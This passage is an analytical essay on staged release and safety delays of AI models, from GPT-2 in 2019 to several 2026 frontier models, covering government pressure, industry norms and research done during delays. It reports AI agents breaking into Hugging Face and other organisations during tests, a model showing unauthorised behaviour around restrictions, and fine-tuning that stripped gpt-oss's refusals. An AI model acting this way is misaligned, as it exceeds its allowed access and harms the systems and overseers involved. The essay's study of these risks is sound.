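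This makes Sol the closest case in 2026 to GPT-2, because OpenAI thought it was probably safe enough to publish but still held it back. But OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-2 against the wishes of much of its field, whereas it wanted to release Sol widely and deferred to someone else's caution.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after 13 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had given OpenAI permission after the Commerce Department tested the models and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official's account of the rules matches the executive order, but OpenAI's main rival had just lost two products overnight, so treating the government's request as optional would have been risky. The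 Next Web (2026) interpreted OpenAI's cooperation as an attempt to avoid something more coercive while still objecting in principle.

Neither side had a written procedure to follow. The agencies' 60 days did not run out until August, so officials and companies were improvising.

### What the laboratories measured

GPT-6 Astra better supports the view that laboratories respond to danger they have measured. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks in the summer, and on 1 September rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to reach that level. In tests on a well-protected browser, Astra did what Sol could not, finding unknown flaws and combining them into a complete attack, so that just opening a file in the browser let the attacker run commands on the computer. It also found two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones.

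OpenAI therefore had results from broadly similar tests on two successive models, and it restricted the more dangerous one on its own initiative. This approach was much more systematic than its decisions about GPT-2. OpenAI was also responding to its own failures. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after agents running on other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July.

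The restriction on ordinary users was short, however. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers could use it for the most advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The highest danger rating in OpenAI's framework therefore led to a delay of some weeks and an apparently permanent limit on certain functions, but it didn't keep the model from the public.

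Google was more cautious with the timing of Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google would withhold the model from the public for now. Google said it needed a phased approach to release such abilities safely and was still adjusting the safeguards with early testers. It planned to open Argon to paying customers next.

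The evidence for Argon's danger is harder to check than the evidence for Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) notes that the results on finding flaws came from internal tests. Google said the model had found a serious flaw in hospital software used worldwide, but did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. There may be good reasons to keep an open flaw in hospital software secret, but Google could have published a hash, as Anthropic did. Google was also taking part in the government's voluntary process, so its caution had at least two causes.

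The worry with GPT-6.1 Astra was about the model's own conduct. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. An assistant that keeps trying is more useful, but also more likely to look for a way around a restriction.

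This is probably the best example in 2026 of a laboratory applying a standard against its commercial interests. OpenAI's researchers raised the concern, and OpenAI gave up a product launch on the eve of its annual developer conference. The announcement was also well timed politically, a day before AI executives met Trump at the White House. But a company that only wanted to look responsible could have done so without giving up a launch.

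Much less is known about Meta. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He was also implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present the delay favourably. Meta disclosed in August that a Muse model had broken into another company during a security test, but Zuckerberg's remark doesn't establish that this caused the delay.

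### Whether a practice followed under pressure is a norm

Restricting the most capable models had become a regular practice by the autumn, at least among companies that host their models. A norm also requires companies to expect such restrictions of each other, and there were some signs that they did. In April, Anthropic invited other developers to help set industry standards. After the Fable 5 dispute, it began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI said in September that it too was working with others on a common rating system.

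Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily somebody can find out about it. Amazon's method would have scored very low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. If officials and developers had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the method's score.

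This is more organised than anything in 2019, when OpenAI often didn't know whom to talk to at other laboratories. But it is still unclear what would happen to a company that skipped the stages. Anthropic received the heaviest penalty of the year, although it had run a two-month preview and given the government and outside testers weeks to attack its safeguards before launch. The security experts who protested objected to the restriction, and laboratories made no comparable protest against a rival for releasing too much.

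Government pressure can make companies behave as if they had a norm. In the earlier example of two laboratories, a government that makes both wait gets them to the better outcome immediately, without either having to trust the other. The companies also avoid ridicule, since nobody can accuse them of self-importance for doing what the US government asked.

A delay under pressure doesn't build trust, because careful and careless companies will both comply. A rival can't tell from the delay which kind of company it is dealing with, so it has no more reason than before to expect restraint when the pressure stops. OpenAI's 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 is therefore poor evidence of a norm, particularly as the company said it disliked the arrangement.

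A practice that begins under pressure can still become a norm if people come to expect it for its own sake. OpenAI's release of Astra two months later is a partial test of this. The company kept a first stage for trusted users and limited the dangerous features based on its own rating. That looks like a habit, but Astra was more dangerous than Sol and the government was still watching. A clean test would need a model that officials had no interest in. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, because OpenAI attributed its decision about that model to its own researchers' concerns.

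Pressure and custom may also work best together, as they seem to in American nuclear power. The 2026 arrangement had penalties but no settled rules for when the government would use them, which makes it harder for a company to learn what counts as careful behaviour.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

The strongest evidence against a norm comes from Anthropic, the company that restricted its models most. In February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it was without adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

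Anthropic did not contradict itself in April, because the old pledge was about developing models and the Mythos preview was about releasing one. The new condition also makes sense in the two-laboratory example, since a company that is well ahead can wait without losing its place, while one that is level with its rivals may get the worst outcome by waiting alone. But a norm of caution is supposed to hold even when caution is inconvenient, and Anthropic had now put in writing that it might not be cautious in that situation.

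Later in the year, Anthropic acted more strictly than its policy required. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as a delay to the release. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports more specifically that the company moved the start of training from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

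Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the decision. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists many incidents in the industry, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. But the delayed model did not yet exist, so nobody could have measured its danger. In that respect the delay is closer to the reasoning behind GPT-2 than any other restriction of the year, although Amodei was preparing for a model he expected to be dangerous rather than practising on one he thought was safe.

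Six weeks is a significant concession if, as Amodei says, the leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also gone public eleven days earlier, and Amodei called the delays costly. But outsiders can't tell how soon the company would otherwise have been ready to train, since it was also setting up new, more secure computing systems.

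Anthropic also extended staged release to its own staff. It will now wait 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future models. The first users of a new model are usually the people who built it, and a model that helps design its successor could do harm even if it is never released to the public.

Amodei doesn't seem to think voluntary restraint is enough. In the same essay, he asked for a law that would require developers to assess risks before training and let regulators block a release or even internal use. A company would have less need for such a law if it were confident that its rivals shared a norm of caution.

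### Developers that published their models

Other developers continued to publish model weights. The Chinese company Xiaomi released the weights of its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, as TechNode reported in *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Meta published the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August, according to the Hindustan Times, and within the same few weeks spoke of delaying another model. Also in August, xAI released Grok 4.6 and claimed that it was as intelligent as GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, according to 9to5Mac. Those two models were already open to everyone, so xAI was not skipping a stage of restricted access that its rivals still observed.

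These releases are compatible with a norm of restricting dangerous models, because the developers may not have had a model that Anthropic or OpenAI would have restricted. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but so could much weaker models, and this doesn't show whether Kimi K2.7 could do what Mythos Preview did.

The gap between laboratories limits what the restrictions can achieve. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so on that estimate a Chinese laboratory would match its abilities between October 2026 and April 2027. If that laboratory publishes the weights, vetting users will no longer keep those abilities from criminals, though software makers will have had those months to fix their programs. Anthropic expected such abilities to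 spread soon, so it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first.

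## What developers did with the time

A delay can make developers more careful only if somebody uses the extra time for safety work that would not otherwise have happened. People did safety work during several delays, but it is harder to show that the delay caused the work, or that the results changed what the developer did next. GPT-2 is the best place to start, because OpenAI and its partners published much of what they did before the full release.

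### GPT-2's research partners

OpenAI began forming research partnerships in May 2019, so the outside groups had at most six of the nine months. Solaiman and colleagues described the four projects in the report that accompanied the full model in November.

| Partner | Subject | Results published with the November report |
|---|---|---|
| Cornell University | Whether readers believe GPT-2's news stories | Surveys of readers |
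| Middlebury Institute of International Studies | How extremists could use the model | A fine-tuning experiment and a small test of detection |
| University of Oregon | Bias in the model's text | None |
| University of Texas at Austin | Detecting the text after somebody has fine-tuned the model | None |

Each partner negotiated its own legal agreement with OpenAI, which may be one reason there were so few partners. A partner had to report on its research every four weeks and show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Solaiman and colleagues suggested that developers could instead vet researchers once and give them several models on the same terms.

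### Whether readers believed GPT-2

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her colleague Miles McCain first tested GPT-2's best stories. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article, generated about 20 continuations with each size of model, and kept the few most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, close to the score for the real article.

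Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection, because a propagandist who wanted thousands of stories could not choose each one by hand. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 paid online workers each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

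| Parameters | Average credibility score | Gain over the next smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

The last gain was too small to be statistically significant. Many readers noticed mistakes and explained them away, though one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested in their comments that a machine had written it.

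OpenAI said the small difference between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the full one. Research done during the delay therefore affected the decision, which is better evidence for staged release than the mere fact that research was done.

The comparison was lenient, however, because OpenAI had already published the 774-million-parameter model in August, and the gain in credibility at that step was more than three times as large. A developer that compares each model only with the last one it published can approve many small increases without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable, even though ten increases of 0.19 would add almost two points.

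### Propaganda to order

The Middlebury researchers wanted to know whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to its own cause. They collected manifestos, speeches and other texts from white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each collection. They had each copy complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world.

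The copies quickly picked up the vocabulary of their sources. When the researchers used software to sort about 50 outputs from each copy by topic, most fell into groups that matched the four ideologies. The arguments were less reliable. For example, the white-supremacist copy called for the destruction of Christianity in one passage, probably because a manifesto in its training data had quoted anti-Christian arguments to rebut them.

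Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for the Grover detector to identify. The detector still flagged a small share of the machine-written passages and almost never flagged human writing, which could make it useful against an organised campaign. If it flags 2% of machine-written posts and practically no human ones, a network that publishes 500 machine-written posts would get about ten flags, enough for an investigator to look more closely.

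These findings gave OpenAI some reason to keep the full model private. It had said in August that a partner's findings might change its plans, but it never specified what kind of finding would be serious enough. The Middlebury group showed that misuse was feasible, but OpenAI gave more weight to the lack of evidence that anyone was attempting it. OpenAI used the delay for research, but it published the weights while the group was still planning a linguistic analysis and a survey of extremism experts.

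### Detection without the weights

OpenAI's own staff worked mainly on detection, bias and signs of misuse. Their simplest detector, which used only words and pairs of words, was 88% accurate on text from the smallest GPT-2 but only 74% accurate on text from the largest. Guessing would have scored 50%.

The team built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. This detector was right about 95% of the time and did better than detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. The result partly contradicts the Grover team's claim that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, and so weakens one of the main arguments for publishing such models.

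But the team also found that working with a small model was poor preparation for detecting a large one's text. In one set of tests, a detector trained on the smallest GPT-2's text was 79% accurate on the largest model's text, compared with 96% for a detector trained on the largest model's text. Defenders who had only the small public model would have been considerably worse at detecting the largest model's text.

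They did not need the large model's weights. In May OpenAI had published a collection of text from all four model sizes, which let anyone train a detector on the full model's output six months before its release. This was probably the most useful compromise of the episode, because it met much of the demand for defensive research without giving spammers the generator. It did not help researchers who wanted to fine-tune the model or change how it chose its words, as the Grover team did.

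The work on bias was less extensive. Staff gave GPT-2 short openings, collected at least 100 continuations of each, and sorted them by hand. The model tended to portray criminals as male and to associate God with Christianity. The two largest versions differed significantly only in how they handled languages other than English. Solaiman and colleagues called these tests preliminary and noted that there was no standard way to measure bias.

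OpenAI also watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussion. If so, its own warning had led to some of the discussion it was monitoring. It could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

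### Whether the research needed a delay

Outside researchers could have done most of this work sooner if OpenAI had published everything in February. More of them could have taken part, and none would have needed a legal agreement. On this view, the delay held research back, and the research that went ahead is wrongly counted as a benefit of the delay.

The objection is right about the amount of research, but it overlooks that the research was meant to inform the release decision. A survey of how credible readers find a model's output cannot inform that decision if the weights are already public. The delay also seems to have created pressure inside OpenAI to do the research while the release decision was still open. According to Shevlane, several people on the policy team had to work hard to catch up after the warning about too little research that alarmed "Cameron" in April 2019.

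This is the clearest sign in the GPT-2 case that withholding made people think harder about safety, but it rests on one participant's memory and concerns people whose job was already to think about the effects of AI. It also shows that OpenAI announced the delay before working out how to use it. Even in November, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that they had found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and that developers urgently needed a principled way to do so.

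### The 2019 dinner and the NeurIPS experiment

A real habit of thinking about safety before release should also show up in ordinary work, when nobody has announced a delay. OpenAI and the Partnership on AI made an early attempt to spread this habit at a dinner in March 2019. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley explain in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the guests acted as the review board of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a breakthrough such as realistic synthetic video or software that finds security flaws.

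Afterwards, 20 AI researchers answered a short survey. Some thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured a review before publication, and some preferred to share risky work within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, laboratories should follow common standards rather than each inventing its own.

Leibowicz and colleagues also proposed a sensible way to judge a delay. Other laboratories will probably make the same discovery within months or years, so a developer should ask which defences can be built before then, how long they will take, and who has to build them. OpenAI had no plan covering these points for GPT-2 in February 2019. Anthropic came much closer in 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could fix the flaws the model found.

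One guest hoped to add a check for malicious uses to a laboratory's review process. The check would have applied to every paper, including those nobody thought of withholding, so it would have been better evidence of a habit of thinking about safety than another delayed model. Shevlane records the guest's intention but not whether the laboratory adopted the check.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required authors to include a statement about the broader impact of their work. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* lists this requirement alongside GPT-2's staged release as an early experiment in responsible publication. The requirement reached far more researchers than OpenAI's partnerships did, without delaying anyone's work.

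The requirement made people write about consequences but gave them little reason to write anything uncomfortable. Shevlane notes that authors had an incentive to avoid controversial topics in their statements. He also points to the gap between research and its applications. Someone who finds a slightly faster way to train a model may not know whether a hospital or a secret police force will use it.

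*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 NeurIPS papers and concluded that such a scheme needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. By then NeurIPS had replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

A statement written for a deadline also comes very late, when the researcher has finished the project and wants to publish it. Many guests at the 2019 dinner thought it was easier to prevent misuse when designing a project than after completing it. Staged release has the same problem, since a laboratory that has spent millions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to conclude that it is safe enough.

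### The open-weight model that OpenAI delayed

In July 2025 OpenAI was about to publish the weights of a language model for the first time in years, having already postponed the release once that summer. Just before the planned launch, Sam Altman announced a second delay in a post quoted in PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. He said the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

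The usual way to test an open-weight model is to ask it dangerous questions and count how often it refuses. This reveals little about what a determined person could do with the weights, because they can train the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make its own open-weight model as dangerous as possible before anyone else could. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

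The team worked in three stages:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it on biology with a web browser. Some of the exercises were laboratory instructions into which another AI model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find.
3. They trained it to solve hacking puzzles in a simulated computer environment.

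The normal version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts, which shows why the training was worth doing. The model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for that.

The team then compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level of danger in both biology and cybersecurity. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, and the two models performed about equally on them. The altered model was weaker than o3 at hacking.

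Wallace and colleagues also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On average, the altered version of gpt-oss scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the released version of gpt-oss. The team had not given the other models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated what people could do with them and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

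The study also cast doubt on one of OpenAI's safeguards. The company had removed or reduced some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, hoping to limit the model's dangerous knowledge. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained on twice as much of this material. Without this result, other developers might have relied on the method too heavily.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Outside experts commented on the method, and OpenAI listed which of their recommendations it had and had not adopted. This was a large improvement on the GPT-2 release, when OpenAI had neither a danger threshold nor a direct test of the worst case.

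The approach still has limits. OpenAI could try only the training methods it had in 2025, but people can keep the weights and apply better methods for years. Comparing a model with others already available can also let through a long series of small increases, as it could with GPT-2.

### What happened during the three weeks

SecureBio had probably finished its part of the study before the second delay began in July, so that delay probably doesn't account for all of the work. Wallace and colleagues explain that they left Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, out of SecureBio's tests because its developer released it after that analysis was finished. Kimi K2 came out on 11 July, at almost the same time as Altman's post.

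OpenAI included Kimi K2 in its own biology tests and must have run that comparison after 11 July, so at least some testing took place during the second delay. The comparison helped OpenAI judge what gpt-oss would add to the models people could already download.

OpenAI had most likely planned the study anyway and needed longer to finish or check it. This is less impressive than a delay that leads to new safety research, but it still has value because OpenAI moved the launch when it could have cut the study short. The only public explanation came from OpenAI, so it is also possible that the model was not ready for other reasons.

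The study contributed to the decision to publish, but it did not lead OpenAI to withhold the model. It was still more than a formality, because a worse result could have crossed a threshold OpenAI had set in advance. A test that could have stopped a release is better evidence of careful thinking than a document written after the decision.

### Shorter tests for hosted models

Three months before Altman's post, the Financial Times (2025) reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess some new models. GPT-4's testers had six months. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said people discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

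More efficient testing plausibly explains some of the reduction. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a company that has tested several similar models knows where to look for problems. But automated tests mainly find problems that people already wrote tests for. If testers needed two months to notice a danger in GPT-4, they would probably miss a similarly unexpected one if they had only a week.

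Some companies also released models without first publishing the documents meant to show their safety work. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The companies may still have tested these models, but outsiders could not check that work when the public began using them.

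Within a few months in 2025, OpenAI allowed only days for testing some hosted models but twice postponed an open-weight model. The simplest explanation is that it was more careful when it could not undo a mistake. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but supporters of withholding GPT-2 hoped for a general habit, which would also protect testing time for models that a laboratory could withdraw.

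The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded seven companies in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm, and no company received an overall grade above C+. The same three companies led the December edition, and again no company received a grade above C+.

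These are also three of the companies that most often restricted their models, so restriction and testing are correlated. But they have more money, more safety staff and stronger models than most of their competitors, any of which could explain both the restrictions and the testing. The grades also predate the 2026 restrictions, so they can't show whether those delays improved anyone's habits.

### How to separate cause from correlation

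A simple comparison between delayed and undelayed models would be misleading, because laboratories tend to delay the models that worry them. Suppose a company spends eight weeks testing each model it delays and three weeks testing each of the others. It looks as if a delay adds five weeks of safety work. But if the delayed models are more dangerous, the company would have tested them for longer anyway. Among models that seemed equally dangerous at the start, the figures might be five weeks and four, and the delay would account for only one week. (These numbers are invented.)

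If a laboratory wrote a dated test plan before deciding to delay a release, outsiders could see which tests it added afterwards. It could also record in advance which results would change its decision. For gpt-oss, such a plan would show whether the "additional" tests were new or had already been planned and were running late.

Another approach is to look at delays that a laboratory did not choose. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. Because the suspension did not come from Anthropic's own safety culture, any extra work in those weeks is easier to attribute to the interruption. The suspension probably caused, or at least hurried, the new classifier against the method that Amazon's researchers had found. But the need to satisfy officials who could keep the product offline may have mattered more than the extra time. Anthropic also fixed one known problem and did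 not necessarily look for others.

By contrast, during the 13-day delay of GPT-5.6, OpenAI answered the government's questions but did not announce any new safeguard built because of the wait. So an enforced pause can lead to little visible safety work.

Whether a delay changes how people handle the next model matters most for the argument about GPT-2, but it is also the hardest effect to measure. Researchers would need to follow several laboratories for years and record when each project first considered misuse, who could stop the project, and how often they did. If a delay creates a habit, developers should consider misuse earlier in later projects, including those that nobody expects to restrict, and should keep doing so after managers change or a strong new competitor appears.

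### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI described a clearer example of a delay that changed safeguards. It had paused internal use of a model for long tasks, and the pause led to new tests and monitoring. Cause and effect are fairly easy to see from the order of events, because staff could not have designed tests around failures they had not yet observed.

The same case exposes a weakness in any rule that applies only to release, because a laboratory can follow every stage of a public release and still let its own staff use a model too early. The model was already acting on a real company's computers when it misbehaved.

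The break-in at Hugging Face that month did more damage, and it came from OpenAI's own testing rather than from a customer. The break-ins by Anthropic's models also came from testing. Withholding the models from the public would not have prevented any of these incidents.

Extra testing can add to this danger. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each run of a hacking test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting a model reach a real system. Over 1,000 independent runs, the chance of this happening at least once is about 63%. A laboratory that uses a delay to run many more tests must therefore also make each test safer, for example by cutting the test computers off from the internet. For the most capable models, developers also need a first stage, before the limited preview, to decide whether their own staff and test systems are ready to run the model.
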